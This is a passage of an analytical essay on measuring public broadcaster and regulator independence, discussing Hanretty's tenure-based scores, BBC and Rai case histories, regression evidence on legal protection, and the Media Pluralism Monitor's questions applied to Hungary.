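The total also depends on what counts as a change of government. The Irish Times' *After decade of chaos, UK’s ruling Labour Party gambles on Andy Burnham* (2026) describes how Burnham became prime minister without a general election, after most Labour members of parliament nominated him and nobody stood against him. Truss and Sunak also took over from members of their own party, seven weeks apart. Counting only changes in the party that led the government would leave two cases, in 2010 and 2024. VUL would still be 0, but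 two cases would be even weaker evidence than seven.

Other counting choices do change the score, such as whether to include acting chiefs. The BBC has had three acting directors general between permanent ones, most recently Rhodri Talfan Davies. IBC, a broadcasting trade body, reported that he was to take over on 3 April 2026, the day after Davie stood down. AIB's *Matt Brittin appointed new BBC Director-General* (2026) gives Brittin's start date as 18 May.

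| How to count | TOR | VUL | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent directors general who have left | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus Brittin's time so far | 0.23 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Those who have left, plus the three acting chiefs | 0.30 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Those who have left, with VUL based on the date they announced their departure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.83 |

Hanretty and Koop counted a serving regulator's time only if doing so would not lower TOR. Applied literally, their rule would include Brittin, whose short time in office raises TOR, even though they meant the rule to stop recent appointments from distorting the figure.

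Tony Hall, in the last row of the table, announced on 20 January 2020 that he would leave that summer. Johnson had become prime minister on 24 July 2019, so Hall announced his departure four days before the window closed and left seven months after it closed. Hall said that one person should lead the BBC through both a review due in 2022 and the renewal of its charter in 2027. That may have been his only reason, but the announcement also came five weeks after an election victory by a prime minister who had questioned the licence fee, and the dates alone don't show whether he had others.

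The measure is more clearly wrong about Greg Dyke's departure. A BBC radio report had accused the government of exaggerating the evidence about Iraq's weapons, which led to a furious dispute. After the death of David Kelly, the government scientist who had been the report's source, a judge, Lord Hutton, held an inquiry that sharply criticised the BBC. Its chairman and Dyke both resigned in January 2004, and Hanretty describes them as forced out. No departure in the table had more to do with a quarrel between the BBC and the government, but Tony Blair had been prime minister since 1997, so Dyke's departure adds nothing to VUL and enters the score only as a tenure of four years.

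George Entwistle resigned in November 2012 after 54 days as the BBC's director-general. *Newsnight*, a current affairs programme, had broadcast a false allegation of child abuse that led people to identify a former Conservative Party treasurer. The BBC was already in difficulty over its handling of abuse by the presenter Jimmy Savile. Politicians criticised the BBC loudly, but Entwistle resigned because of a serious failure in its own journalism. Leaving him out of the calculation would raise the score from 0.90 to 0.92, while leaving Dyke out would raise it by only about 0.005. Because Entwistle's tenure was so short, the formula gives the editorial failure about four times the weight of Dyke's row with the government.

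Tim Davie's resignation is harder to classify. The Irish Examiner's *Former Google executive Matt Brittin announced as BBC director-general* dates it to November 2025, when Deborah Turness, the head of BBC News, also resigned. The Express Tribune's *Ex-Google executive Brittin named new BBC boss, to steer reform* connects it to a misleading edit of a speech by Donald Trump, who has sued the BBC for $10 billion. The BBC made the error, and Trump, as a foreign president, has no say over its charter or income. His lawsuit might still make editors more cautious, which would be a loss of independence under Hanretty's definition. The formula uses only the length of Davie's tenure, five years and seven months.

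### Comparing the scores with other evidence

Hanretty compared the scores with opinion polls from five countries and reported that the public's answers matched the broadcasters' ranking.

| Broadcaster | What respondents believed | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, 2004 | It is independent of the government | 42% | 0.89 |
| DR, 2006 | It is independent of the government | 38% | 0.89 |
| CBC, 1999 | It is independent of the government | 35% | 0.86 |
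| French media in general, 2003 | They are independent of political interests | 22% | 0.72 (public television to 2000) |
| Rai, 1988 | It is "outside of politics" | 4.1% | 0.81 (1975–93) |

The order fits for the first four broadcasters but not for Rai. The Rai poll dates from 1988, and Rai's score for that period is 0.81, well above the French one. Rai belongs at the bottom only on its score for 1993 to 2004, which is 0.42, and a 1988 poll is not evidence about those years. The French question was about the media as a whole. Hanretty argued that public television would have done no better, since the same survey found that people trusted it about as much as other media. He also notes that the British poll came shortly after the Hutton inquiry, which probably lowered the BBC's figure.

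Hanretty and Koop combined TOR and VUL for 87 regulatory agencies in Western Europe, using the tenures of 321 chief executives. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.33, mainly because VUL was 0 at many agencies, some of which had seen few changes of government. Hanretty and Koop also changed the formula, rescaling each measure to have the same average and spread before combining them, so that neither would count for more merely because its values varied more. A score therefore gives an agency's position relative to the others and no longer falls between 0 and 1.

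Hanretty and Koop compared their results with a measure by the political scientist Martino Maggetti, the percentage of chiefs who left before completing two thirds of their term. The correlation was 0.67. They concluded that their scores did not just reflect national habits, such as chiefs in some countries generally staying longer. This is reasonable because Maggetti's measure compares each chief's time in office with the term set by law or contract. But both measures are based on when chiefs leave, so neither can detect a chief who stays in the job and obeys the government.

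### Chiefs who stay because they obey

Hanretty argues that observational equivalence, the difficulty of telling an independent chief from an obedient one, exists "in theory but not in practice". Following Cukierman, Hanretty looks for suspiciously long tenures. Cukierman's examples were the central bank governors of Iceland, Denmark and Britain, who served 33, 20 and 10 years on average. Hanretty set the threshold at twelve years, three times the usual length of a parliament, and only twelve of the 266 broadcasting chiefs exceeded it. Most of them took office before television grew rapidly in the late 1970s and 1980s, and the histories of their broadcasters showed little sign of subservience. The exception was Ettore Bernabei, who ran Rai from 1961 to 1974 in close sympathy with the governing Christian Democrats.

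Hanretty and Koop repeated the test for regulators and found 26 chiefs who had served at least twelve years. They set aside 18 whose agencies had a VUL of 0, because they took this to mean subservience was unlikely. This reasoning is circular, because a chief who pleased every government would also produce a VUL of 0. Their evidence about the other eight is better, because they looked at what those chiefs had done. Valfrid Paulsson, the first head of Sweden's environmental agency, successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. Gordon Borrie ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, mostly under Conservative governments, and then entered the House of Lords as a Labour peer.

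The threshold is also too high to settle the question. An obedient chief might stay for five or six years, retire on good terms and hand over to someone equally obedient. The dates would look normal, and the broadcaster would score about 0.9. Detecting such cases would require biographies like Paulsson's for the many chiefs with ordinary tenures as well.

### Departures outside the window

VUL counts only departures within six months of a change of government, a limit that Hanretty admits is partly arbitrary. Governments may have good reason to wait longer. When Silvio Berlusconi returned to power in May 2001, the Rai board appointed by the left still had nine months left in its mandate. After it expired, the top management changed so much that Hanretty considered the turnover political, but it came too late to count. In Britain, Labour won the 1997 election and waited about three years before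 declining to reappoint several regulators, including John Bridgeman, the head of the Office of Fair Trading. Some observers told a journalist that Bridgeman was really dropped for refusing politically inspired demands for inquiries.

Other chiefs leave before the six-month window opens. At the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public stations in the United States, only one of its presidents resigned within six months of a change of US president or of control of Congress. Three others, John Macy, Donald Ledwig and Robert Coonrod, each resigned in the July before a presidential election. Hanretty could not tell whether they were anticipating the result. If they were, VUL moves in the wrong direction, because a chief who resigns expecting a hostile government lowers the score by sparing the new government the need to act.

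A longer window would catch the cases in Italy and Britain but would also include more departures unrelated to the change of government. If chiefs stay five years on average, a one-year window would include an unrelated departure about one time in five.

### Weak chiefs and strong boards

Counting chief executives' departures makes sense only if chief executives run the broadcaster. Hanretty was at first untroubled by the possibility that they don't, since a government that replaced a powerful board might replace the director general too. The historical research changed this view. Until the 1980s the director general of Danmarks Radio (DR) relied heavily on the heads of television and radio, who defended their own territory. Politicians were far more involved in DR's board than in the BBC's board of governors, and they had less reason to care who was director general.

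Denmark's DR has the same score as the BBC, 0.89, but Hanretty concluded that it was less independent. Both broadcasters lost their directors general after covering the Iraq war. In Britain it took a judicial inquiry to bring this about, while DR's board removed Christian Nissen on its own. Sweden's score of 0.86 is misleadingly low, because the reorganisation of its broadcaster in the 1970s may have caused some of the turnover. After studying six broadcasters in detail, Hanretty put the BBC and the Swedish companies near the top, RTÉ and DR below them, and Rai and RTVE last.

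### Rai from 1975 to 1993

The largest error was for Rai, which scored 0.81 for 1975 to 1993, close to Sweden's score. These were the classic years of *lottizzazione*, the division of posts among the parties. According to one unwritten formula, every round of appointments gave six posts to the Christian Democrats, three to the Communists, two to the Socialists and one each to three smaller parties. In 1986 the Communists gained the right to choose the director of the third television channel and the editor of its news. Bruno Vespa, a leading presenter, said in an interview that the Christian Democrats were his "reference point", and his career did not suffer. In a poll of members of parliament, 48 per cent wanted to keep the division of channels between parties and 31 per cent wanted to change it.

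The parties could do all this without replacing the director general because the 1975 law had made the post weak. To prevent another Bernabei, its drafters gave the management of the company to a board of sixteen and gave each news programme its own director and staff. The director general was left to mediate between factions. Three men held the post in quick succession after the reform, and then Biagio Agnes stayed from 1982 to 1990. Agnes was a stronger figure than the others, but Hanretty attributes his survival to deadlock. The parties could not agree on nominations to the board, so the old board stayed on as a caretaker and kept Agnes in his post. His long tenure raised Rai's score even though it resulted from party control.

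VUL was also a poor guide to Italy in these years because the country formed a new government about once a year and the Christian Democrats belonged to every one. Chiefs who stayed two or three years could leave after only a fraction of those changes, so VUL was bound to be low. A new cabinet with the same dominant party also had little reason to replace the director general.

In 1993, after corruption scandals had destroyed the old parties, parliament cut Rai's board to five members with two-year terms. The first new board, nicknamed the professors, tried to remove executives who owed their posts to politics, and lasted one year. Turnover rose and the score fell to 0.42. But Hanretty concluded that Rai had become more independent, because the reform had considerably reduced the parties' influence over hiring, so the score had moved in the wrong direction. Hanretty thought it more likely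 that the earlier score was too high than that the later one was too low.

How much Rai improved is debatable. In 2002 Berlusconi, as prime minister, publicly said that three presenters had made "criminal" use of public television and told the new management to prevent it from happening again. Rai then discontinued the programme of one, Enzo Biagi, and did not renew the contract of another, Michele Santoro. Hanretty found no evidence that Berlusconi had asked the board directly to do this. A score of 0.42 may be about right for those years, even if the two-year terms account for part of it, but comparing it with 0.81 is misleading.

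### Possible repairs

Counting early exits, as Maggetti does, would correct some of these errors. A chief who completes a two-year term, or a single six-year term, has not left early, so short legal terms would no longer look like interference. But the count requires a stated term, and some chiefs have none. It also ignores refusals to reappoint, the most common method of removal among regulators. It would therefore miss Bridgeman's case and that of a chief who resigned in the last months of a term to avoid a refusal.

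Researchers could also apply TOR and VUL to boards, as Hanretty suggested for broadcasters whose boards hold the real power. This would probably lower DR's score. Measuring board turnover might not have helped with Rai in the 1980s, because the deadlock that kept Agnes in office also kept the board in place. The high share of party politicians on Rai's board would have been a much better warning sign.

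The most promising way to improve the measure is to find out why each chief left. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) did something similar for central banks, documenting the timing and political drivers of 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. The work would be slower for broadcasters, because the reasons appear mostly in the national press and Hanretty's sample has twice as many chiefs. Official statements would not be enough, because chiefs under pressure often resign before they are dismissed and seldom blame a minister in their resignation letters. Hanretty and Koop found few outright dismissals among regulators for the first of these reasons, as most chiefs "tend to jump before they are pushed".

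At the BBC, most coders would probably classify Dyke's departure as political and Entwistle's as editorial. They might disagree about Davie's, and about Hall's too if they gave weight to the timing of the announcement. With only five departures, the political share could be anywhere from one in five to three in five. Researchers would therefore need to publish their reasons for each classification along with the totals, so that others could recalculate the share.

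## Do stronger laws go with greater independence? The statistical studies

If legal protection works, broadcasters with stronger laws should be more independent in practice. Hanretty tested this on the thirty-six cases that have both a legal protection score and a turnover score. Comparing the two scores directly would reveal little about the effect of the laws, because countries with good broadcasting laws may differ from their neighbours in other ways that help their broadcasters. Hanretty therefore used regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes on average when one factor changes and the other factors in the calculation stay the same.

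### Thirty-six broadcasters

Besides legal protection, the regression included the size of each country's market for news, which Hanretty measured by the number of daily newspapers sold per 1,000 people in 1975. Newspapers concentrate on news more than radio or television do, and in many countries the state had a monopoly on broadcasting for decades. Circulation figures from later years might have been affected by some broadcasters' early history.

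Two more factors came from earlier writers. Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini, who classified Western media systems, argued that neutral journalism seems less plausible where very different views of the world compete. Hanretty tested this with experts' ratings of how far apart each country's parties were on the left-right scale. Eva Etzioni-Halevy had suggested in 1987 that politicians who are used to giving civil servants partisan orders will treat broadcasters the same way, although a comparison of broadcasters in Britain, Australia, Israel and West Germany did not support this. Hanretty measured political interference in the civil service with a 2006 survey that asked business executives whether the public service was free from it. The regression also corrects for formerly communist countries, whose governments had kept newspaper circulation artificially high.

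| Factor | Effect, all factors | p-value | Effect, reduced model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection (0 to 1) | 0.322 | 0.087 | 0.411 | 0.020 |
| Newspaper circulation (logarithm) | 0.109 | 0.051 | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| Party polarisation | 0.001 | 0.951 | left out | |
| Civil service free from interference | 0.031 | 0.142 | left out | |
| Correction for formerly communist countries | −0.037 | below 0.001 | −0.038 | below 0.001 |
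| Adjusted R-squared | 0.580 | | 0.537 | |

The p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Adjusted R-squared is the share of the variation in independence that the factors together account for, lowered to allow for the number of factors.

With all the factors included, legal protection was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Hanretty set this version aside because it had too many terms for thirty-six cases, and because its errors were uneven in size, which makes p-values unreliable. When he dropped polarisation and the civil service, the unevenness disappeared and the p-value for legal protection fell to 0.020. No single broadcaster was responsible for the result.

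Hanretty concluded that neither of the discarded factors had any effect. This is clearly right for polarisation but less clear for the civil service. The model with all the factors fits the data better even after adjusting for the extra terms, and a joint test of the discarded pair, calculated from the two published fits, gives a p-value of about 0.09. Including them also shrinks the effect of legal protection by more than a fifth. Part of the apparent effect of broadcasting law may therefore come from a wider habit among politicians in certain countries of leaving public bodies alone.

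### The size of the effect

The reduced model amounts to this formula:

independence = −0.126 + 0.411 × legal protection + 0.125 × ln(circulation)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and for formerly communist countries the last multiplier drops from 0.125 to 0.087. The weakest law in the sample scored 0.15 and the strongest 0.82. Going from the weakest to the strongest raises predicted independence by 0.67 × 0.411, or about 0.28, which is the gap between Portugal's RTP and Austria's ORF. The estimate is imprecise, since its p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for this increase that runs from a negligible 0.05 or so to a very large 0.50 or so.

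Hanretty put this more strongly in the thesis, writing that in a country with average newspaper circulation, going from no legal protection to full protection would take a broadcaster from "negligible to almost total" independence. For a country with 250 newspapers per 1,000 people, the formula gives 0.56 with no protection and 0.98 with full protection. A score of 0.98 is close to total independence, but 0.56 is not negligible. It equals the score of Spain's RTVE, and five cases in the sample scored lower. Hanretty added that no real law is at either extreme.

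The abstract of the journal article, *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (2009), is more restrained. It attributes "a high degree" of independence to the law once the size of the news market is taken into account. The article's notes also report a test of whether politicians might hesitate to interfere with a broadcaster that dominates its market, for fear of seeming to grab power. Audience share had no significant effect when added to the regression.

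Hanretty later summarised the findings in the British Academy's *Public service broadcasting's continued rude health*, writing that law and the news market explain around half of the variation in independence and that the market explains about twice as much as the law. The two are closer in the thesis, where raising circulation from 100 to 500 newspapers per 1,000 people adds 0.20 to predicted independence and replacing the weakest law with the strongest adds 0.28.

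The figure of one half also depends heavily on the correction for formerly communist countries. The eleven broadcasters in those countries average 0.58 and the other twenty-five cases average 0.80, a difference that accounts for about a third of the variation in the scores. Hanretty intended the correction only to adjust for inflated newspaper sales, and argued that communism had left no common legacy for the press, since Soviet doctrine applied very differently in Poland, Estonia and Russia. But for a country with 250 newspapers per 1,000 people, the correction has the same effect as cutting circulation to about 47. Inflated sales are unlikely to explain so large an adjustment, so the correction probably reflects something else these countries shared, such as young institutions or weak courts.

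Part of the relationship between law and practice is also built into the measures. The legal score is higher when the chief executive's term is longer, and the turnover score rises when chiefs stay longer. If a country lengthens its director general's term from three years to six, and chiefs always serve exactly one full term, the legal score goes up by 0.05 and the independence score by 0.08, even if politicians behave as before. Rai's 1993 reform lowered both scores because it set two-year terms.

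### How a news market might protect a broadcaster

Hanretty offers a theory to explain the connection between newspaper sales and the independence of television. He argues that politicians interfere to win votes, and that they have less to gain from changing the staff where strict rules govern the newsroom. Journalists are more likely to develop such rules in countries with a large market for news.

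Hanretty describes this with a simple model. A political scale runs from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, and a fully informed, neutral observer would report a given event at 5. A neutral journalist's reports scatter around 5, while those of a right-wing journalist at 9 scatter around some point between 5 and 9. Editorial rules of strictness r exclude any report more than 1/r from the neutral point. If r is 0.25, the limit is four units, so replacing a right-wing journalist with a left-wing one could move a report by as much as eight units. If r is 1, the limit is one unit, and the same replacement could move a report by at most two.

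The theory gives two reasons why larger markets should produce stricter rules. As newspapers sold more copies, they could employ more full-time journalists, who formed associations and wrote codes of conduct, partly to raise their own standing. In the countries that Hanretty compared, these associations tended to form earlier where circulation was higher (the correlation between circulation and founding year was −0.5). Large markets also supported press agencies, which sold the same reports to newspapers of all political leanings and therefore had to avoid slanting them. A public broadcaster could borrow rules from either the associations or the agencies.

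Rules also help managers answer complaints. If a programme followed the rules, the broadcaster can tell an angry minister that it did nothing wrong. If the rules were too loose, it can tighten them and so remove the case for punishing anyone.

The regression tests only the relationship between the first and last steps in this chain, because Hanretty could not measure editorial rules in thirty-six organisations. Hanretty intended the histories of six broadcasters to cover the steps between.

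| Country | Market for news | Written internal code | Complaints body or ombudsman | Independence, as judged from the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Large | From 1960 | From 1933 | High |
| United Kingdom | Large | From 1987 | From 1971 | High |
| Ireland | Moderate | From 1989 | None | Moderate |
| Denmark | Moderate | From 2003 | From 2004 | Moderate |
| Italy | Small | None | None | Low |
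| Spain | Small | None | From 2007 | Low |

The histories are good evidence that rules protect broadcasters. Irish politicians objected that RTÉ had broken an agreement with the parties by inviting the head of the National Farmers' Association onto a programme. RTÉ pointed out that the agreement covered only politicians. Later, the Irish minister Michael Higgins lifted a legal ban on coverage of the republican party Sinn Féin after RTÉ's authority promised to follow guidelines of its own. In Britain, when the home secretary, Jim Callaghan, criticised violence on television, the BBC revised its guidelines and the matter went no further.

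Hanretty argues that complaints in Denmark escalated quickly because DR had no thorough rules for settling them. In March 2003, for example, the culture minister, Brian Mikkelsen, wrote to the chairman of DR's board that the cabinet was very dissatisfied with DR's coverage of the Iraq war, and that many in the governing parties wanted to privatise it. In Britain, the BBC's rules did not save its leaders in the dispute over Iraq, but Hanretty thinks they had reduced the argument to fine points of the guidelines before the Hutton inquiry began.

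The evidence that large news markets produced these rules is much weaker. Sweden's broadcaster was the only one to openly adopt a code written by journalists, and it did so to head off action by parliament. British journalists formed a union but wrote no code. The news agency Reuters helped the BBC with its earliest rules for reading the news, but that was well before the important waves of rule-making in the late 1930s and early 1980s. RTÉ's agreement with the parties followed a British model, so Ireland seems to have learned from Britain and taken little from its own press.

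In Italy the state made journalism a protected profession without first requiring journalists to show specialised knowledge, which may have delayed a written code. Spain had an equally small market, but its government paid for journalists' education and its press became more professional than Italy's. Hanretty suggests that the market's influence may be too slow and diffuse to appear in particular events. If so, the histories cannot confirm it.

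They do suggest that strong, long-serving managers such as Reith and Rydbeck matter. Denmark had a moderately large news market and a newspaper consortium that supplied its broadcast news, but no manager with enough authority to impose a code. In this account, long tenure helps cause independence, whereas the regression uses it to measure independence.

The histories also cast doubt on parts of the legal index. Governments seemed to make little use of their power over the licence fee, perhaps because appointments were a more convenient tool. Hanretty recommended leaving the method of appointing boards out of future indexes, since the existing grades may give higher scores to methods that protect independence less. The effect of 0.411 is therefore an average over rules, some of which may matter a great deal and others not at all.

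### Politicians who write good laws and also keep them

Law and practice could be correlated even if the law had no effect. Politicians' respect for their broadcaster, or their wish to control it, may affect both how strong a statute they give it and how much they interfere. In that case, copying the law into another country would achieve nothing.

Hanretty accepts that this is a real danger in parliamentary systems, where a disciplined majority can change a law quickly. Where several institutions must agree to a change, laws tend to outlast the politicians who passed them, so it is safer to treat the laws as a cause. The thesis then looks at how broadcasting laws have changed. If politicians rewrote them to interfere, many reforms should have made interference easier.

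Hanretty found only three main reforms of that kind. Australia and New Zealand abolished the licence fee because its real value had fallen too far for it to be worth collecting. Italy's 1993 law gave Rai's board terms of only two years, but parliament expected the law to be temporary. Reforms in Spain, Ireland, Sweden and Italy (in 1975 and 2004) all reduced politicians' discretion. France's 2008 reform was harder to classify, because it linked the licence fee to inflation but let the government appoint the head of the public television group.

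This reply answers only half of the objection. It makes it less likely that hostile governments loosened the laws so they could interfere with their broadcasters. But a government that already intended to interfere less might well pass a law reducing politicians' discretion, which would produce the same list of reforms. To tell whether the law or the government's intentions made broadcasters more independent, researchers need evidence from before and after a reform, preferably under politicians who did not choose it.

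Politicians also have reasons other than respect for independence to strengthen a law. A government that expects to lose the next election may protect a public body to tie the hands of its successors. Gilardi (2007) tested such explanations for the formal independence of central banks and regulators in Western Europe. Uncertainty about re-election and the number of veto players mattered for both kinds of body, but in opposite directions. This result does not fit a simple account in which good intentions produce good laws. If governments protect public bodies for many reasons, attitudes towards independence are less likely to explain the whole correlation.

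The law can also change because of what a body does. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (2022) studies conflicts between European politicians and regulators they had created, in fields such as energy and communications, and examines when the politicians went on to reverse or revise the powers they had granted. A regulator that had acted independently could therefore end up with a weaker law, and the correlation between law and practice would then understate the law's real effect.

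### Regulators in seventeen countries

Hanretty and Koop repeated the test on 87 regulators in seventeen West European countries. Their sample was larger and included several agencies in most countries, so they could use a multilevel regression. This method gives each country its own baseline, because agencies under the same government are likely to resemble one another.

The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.03, which is practically zero. On its own, the strength of an agency's statute did not predict whether its chiefs were replaced when the government changed.

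An effect appeared once the calculation included the rule of law and the number of veto players. Hanretty and Koop measured the rule of law with a World Bank index that combines 77 indicators from 31 sources. They reasoned that politicians who are used to obeying judges will also tolerate regulators, which often make decisions much as courts do. Veto players matter because a minister who needs the agreement of coalition partners finds it harder to punish an agency.

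A made-up example shows how results of this kind can arise. One country has a strong rule of law and two regulators, whose statutes score 0.2 and 0.4 and whose actual independence scores 1.2 and 1.4. Another country has a weaker rule of law and two regulators, whose statutes score 0.6 and 0.8 but whose actual independence scores only 1.1 and 1.3. In each country, the regulator with the stronger statute is more independent by 0.2. Across all four regulators, the correlation between statutory and actual independence is exactly zero, because the country with the stronger statutes has the weaker rule of law.

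In the real data, too, stronger statutes must tend to occur where the rule of law is weaker or governments face fewer veto players. One plausible reason is that parliaments write more safeguards into a statute when they do not trust ministers to restrain themselves, while parliaments in countries with a long habit of restraint may see less need for them. In that case, a direct comparison of law and practice will understate the law's effect.

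Hanretty and Koop's scale for actual independence runs from −2.03 to 1.88. A difference of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, goes with a difference of about 0.56 on this scale. The corresponding figures are 0.25 for formal independence and 0.24 for the number of veto players. Neither the importance of an agency's policy area to politicians nor the extent to which networks of firms coordinated the economy made a difference.

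Hanretty and Koop asked what it would take to make Greece's financial markets regulator as independent as Germany's. After the 2004 election, a new Greek government had replaced the agency's entire board. The gap between the two regulators was almost 2.25 points, and going from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest adds only about 1.0. To close the gap, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give its regulator one of the three strongest statutes. Even so, the researchers were optimistic about reform, because a parliament can amend a statute in months but has no comparable way to improve the rule of law.

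The result held when Hanretty and Koop used Gilardi's original index, when they used a different measure of the rule of law, and when they used data for a period of no more than twenty years. *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* suggests in a note that earlier studies found little connection between law and practice because they measured the wrong legal features. For regulators, however, changing the index made little difference, and the correlation of 0.03 came from the improved version. Leaving out the rule of law was a larger problem than the choice of index.

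In another check, Hanretty and Koop extended the six-month window for political vulnerability to nine or twelve months, and the p-value for formal independence rose slightly above 0.10. A longer window includes more unrelated departures, which could obscure a real effect, but a finding that depends on a partly arbitrary limit is fragile. The evidence for an effect on the turnover rate was also weak, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, so most of the support comes from political vulnerability, which averaged only 0.09.

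Another possible problem is that the sources behind the measure of the rule of law partly reflect how governments treat public bodies such as regulators. If so, the calculation uses something close to the outcome as one of its explanations. This would exaggerate the importance of the rule of law, and could affect the estimate for formal independence in either direction.

These findings complicate the study of broadcasters because its regression includes no measure of corruption or the rule of law, though Hanretty's thesis discusses both as possible explanations. The estimated effect of 0.411 is too high if countries with a strong rule of law also give their broadcasters strong laws, and too low if broadcasting follows the pattern among regulators. The correction for formerly communist countries probably captures some of the differences in corruption and the rule of law, but not those between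 Italy and Norway. The data are in a public archive, so other researchers could add the missing measures.

### Studies that found no effect

Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) reached a different conclusion from Hanretty and Koop. They summarise it as finding that regulators' actual independence depended on an agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators and the number of veto players, and that formal independence was not an important cause.

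Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for finding necessary and sufficient conditions. Each agency gets a score from 0 to 1 for its degree of membership in sets such as "formally independent agencies" and "agencies independent in practice". If formal independence were sufficient for independence in practice, every agency would score at least as high in practice as on paper. If it were necessary, no agency would score higher in practice than on paper. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) concluded in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that it was neither, both for independence from politicians and for independence from the industries that an agency regulates.

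The regressions and the individual cases conflict less than they seem to. Regression estimates whether stronger statutes help on average, and they can do so despite many exceptions. One obedient agency with strong legal protection is enough to show that a strong statute is not sufficient for independence, and one independent agency with weak protection shows that it is not necessary. Among broadcasters, the BBC had great independence with modest legal protection, while the 1975 law did not free Rai from the political parties.

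Researchers still disagree about whether an agency's age affects its independence in practice. Maggetti found that it did, while Hanretty and Koop found no significant effect and left age out of their final models. They admitted that their data were poorly suited to the question, since each agency had one score for its whole life. An agency that began under a ministry's control and gradually became independent would appear moderately independent throughout. They suggested that this might explain why others had found no link between law and practice.

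Maggetti also found, contrary to expectation, that regulators were more independent from politicians in countries where business and government work through close networks. The proposed explanation was that "an agency cannot be a servant of two masters", so one that is close to the firms it regulates may be better able to resist ministers. A broadcaster's high independence from politicians can also result from dependence on somebody else.

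Hanretty and Koop also cite studies that took other approaches. Egeberg and Trondal found in 2009 that officials in Norwegian agencies paid less attention to political signals than officials in ministries. Research on agencies in Norway, Ireland and Flanders found that formal structure mattered, along with size, political prominence and national administrative traditions. Daniel Carpenter's history of American agencies in the early twentieth century traced their independence to the reputations and wide networks of supporters their officials built. None of these findings is about broadcasters, but a large and loyal audience might give a public broadcaster some protection in the way Carpenter describes.

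### Courts and central banks

Researchers have asked the same question about judges. Hanretty and Koop list a 2007 study by Bernd Hayo and Stefan Voigt among those that trace actual independence to formal independence. The study measured the independence of supreme courts partly by turnover. Courts are a useful comparison because politicians have strong reasons to influence them, as they do broadcasters, and because a government that ignores a court's legal protection also weakens the institution that would normally enforce such protection.

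Cukierman and colleagues found that stronger laws on central bank independence went with lower inflation only in industrial countries, as one would expect if a statute constrains politicians only where they generally obey the law. This evidence is indirect because inflation also depends on many other things. Hanretty and Koop describe the research on whether independence leads to better policy, most of it about central banks, as inconclusive.

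There is some evidence of a similar divide among regulators. Using measures based on turnover, Jacint Jordana and Carles Ramió found that agencies in Latin America were on average less independent than those in Western Europe. Hanretty and Koop consider this consistent with the difference in the rule of law between the two regions. They expect the rule of law to matter in newer democracies too, although their own sample contained only long-established ones.

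## Expert questionnaires: the Media Pluralism Monitor and similar indexes

Anyone can check a legal score or a turnover rate against statutes and newspaper archives. But neither would reveal that a minister had chosen a broadcaster's news editors, or withheld its funding, while leaving the chief executive in place. People who follow the broadcaster closely often know about such interference, so some researchers put the same questions to specialists in many countries and turn the answers into scores.

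The largest project of this kind in Europe is the Media Pluralism Monitor, which the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom at the European University Institute in Florence runs every year. According to the centre, it covers 31 countries with about 200 questions each, on subjects from the safety of journalists to the ownership of newspapers. The EU pays part of the cost, and the European Commission cites the results in its annual report on the rule of law.

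### How answers become a risk score

Blagojev, Bleyer-Simon and colleagues describe the procedure in *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (2025). In each country, a team of independent researchers answers the questions and cites its sources, such as laws, court cases, official statistics, reports by campaign groups and interviews. Staff at the Centre check that each answer has enough evidence and that teams in different countries have judged similar situations alike. A panel of national specialists then reviews the answers that depend most on judgment, and the country team decides whether to change them. A leading media scholar also reviews all the data for some countries, which the Centre chooses because the situation there is changing quickly, the team is new, or the previous edition found high risks.

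The answers become numbers between 0 and 1, as in the indexes of Gilardi and Hanretty, which the Monitor cites as models, but the scale is reversed, so 1 means the greatest risk. A yes-or-no question scores 0 or 1, and a question with the options low, medium and high risk scores 0, 0.5 or 1. If a team cannot find the data, it judges whether the gap is a problem in that country, and the gap can then count as a risk.

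The Centre averages the answers in stages. It groups the questions on public service media into coverage, governance and funding, and averages the three group scores to produce the indicator "Independence of public service media". This is one of five indicators in the area called Political Independence, and a country's overall score is the average of four such areas. The Centre changes an indicator score of 0 per cent to 3 and a score of 100 to 97, to avoid suggesting that a risk is entirely absent or certain.

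Since 2025 the Centre has sorted the scores into six levels: very low risk (0 to 16 per cent), low (17 to 33), medium-low (34 to 50), medium-high (51 to 66), high (67 to 83) and very high (84 to 100). It created them by splitting each of the three earlier levels in two.

A public broadcaster has little effect on its country's overall score. If the indicator rose from 3 to 97 per cent, the score for Political Independence would rise by about 19 points and the overall score by less than 5.

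### Eight questions, applied to Hungary

Questions 143 to 150 in the Centre's *MPM 2026 Questionnaire* are about public service media. Hungary is a useful example because there is plenty of evidence. Viktor Orbán's party alliance governed the country from 2010 until it lost the April 2026 election, and the 2026 edition covers 2025, the alliance's last full year in power. The table gives plausible answers based on the Centre's *Hungary 2026* and on what Blagojev and colleagues reported a year earlier. They are not the Hungarian team's own.

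| Question, shortened | Evidence for Hungary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | | |
| 143. Does a law require impartial news, and does it work? | The law requires balance, but the governing party nominated every member of the council that supervises the media | 0.5 |
| 144. Does the broadcaster have a charter or similar rules guaranteeing impartiality? | It has a public service code | 0 |
| 145. Does it represent politicians and their views fairly in practice? | Coverage favoured the government, and political advertisements appeared as news items | 1 |
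| **Governance** | | |
| 146. Does the law protect the appointment and dismissal of managers from political influence? | There is no independent appointment mechanism | 1 |
| 147. Are these decisions free from political influence in practice? | The government still controlled public media | 1 |
| 148. Are the appointments and dismissals of editors free from it too? | Former staff say that supervisors ordered them to discredit the opposition | 1 |
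| **Funding** | | |
| 149. Does the law ensure adequate funding through fair procedures? | The money comes from the state budget, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| 150. Does the funding work independently of the government's discretion in practice? | Politicians can cut or delay the money | 1 |

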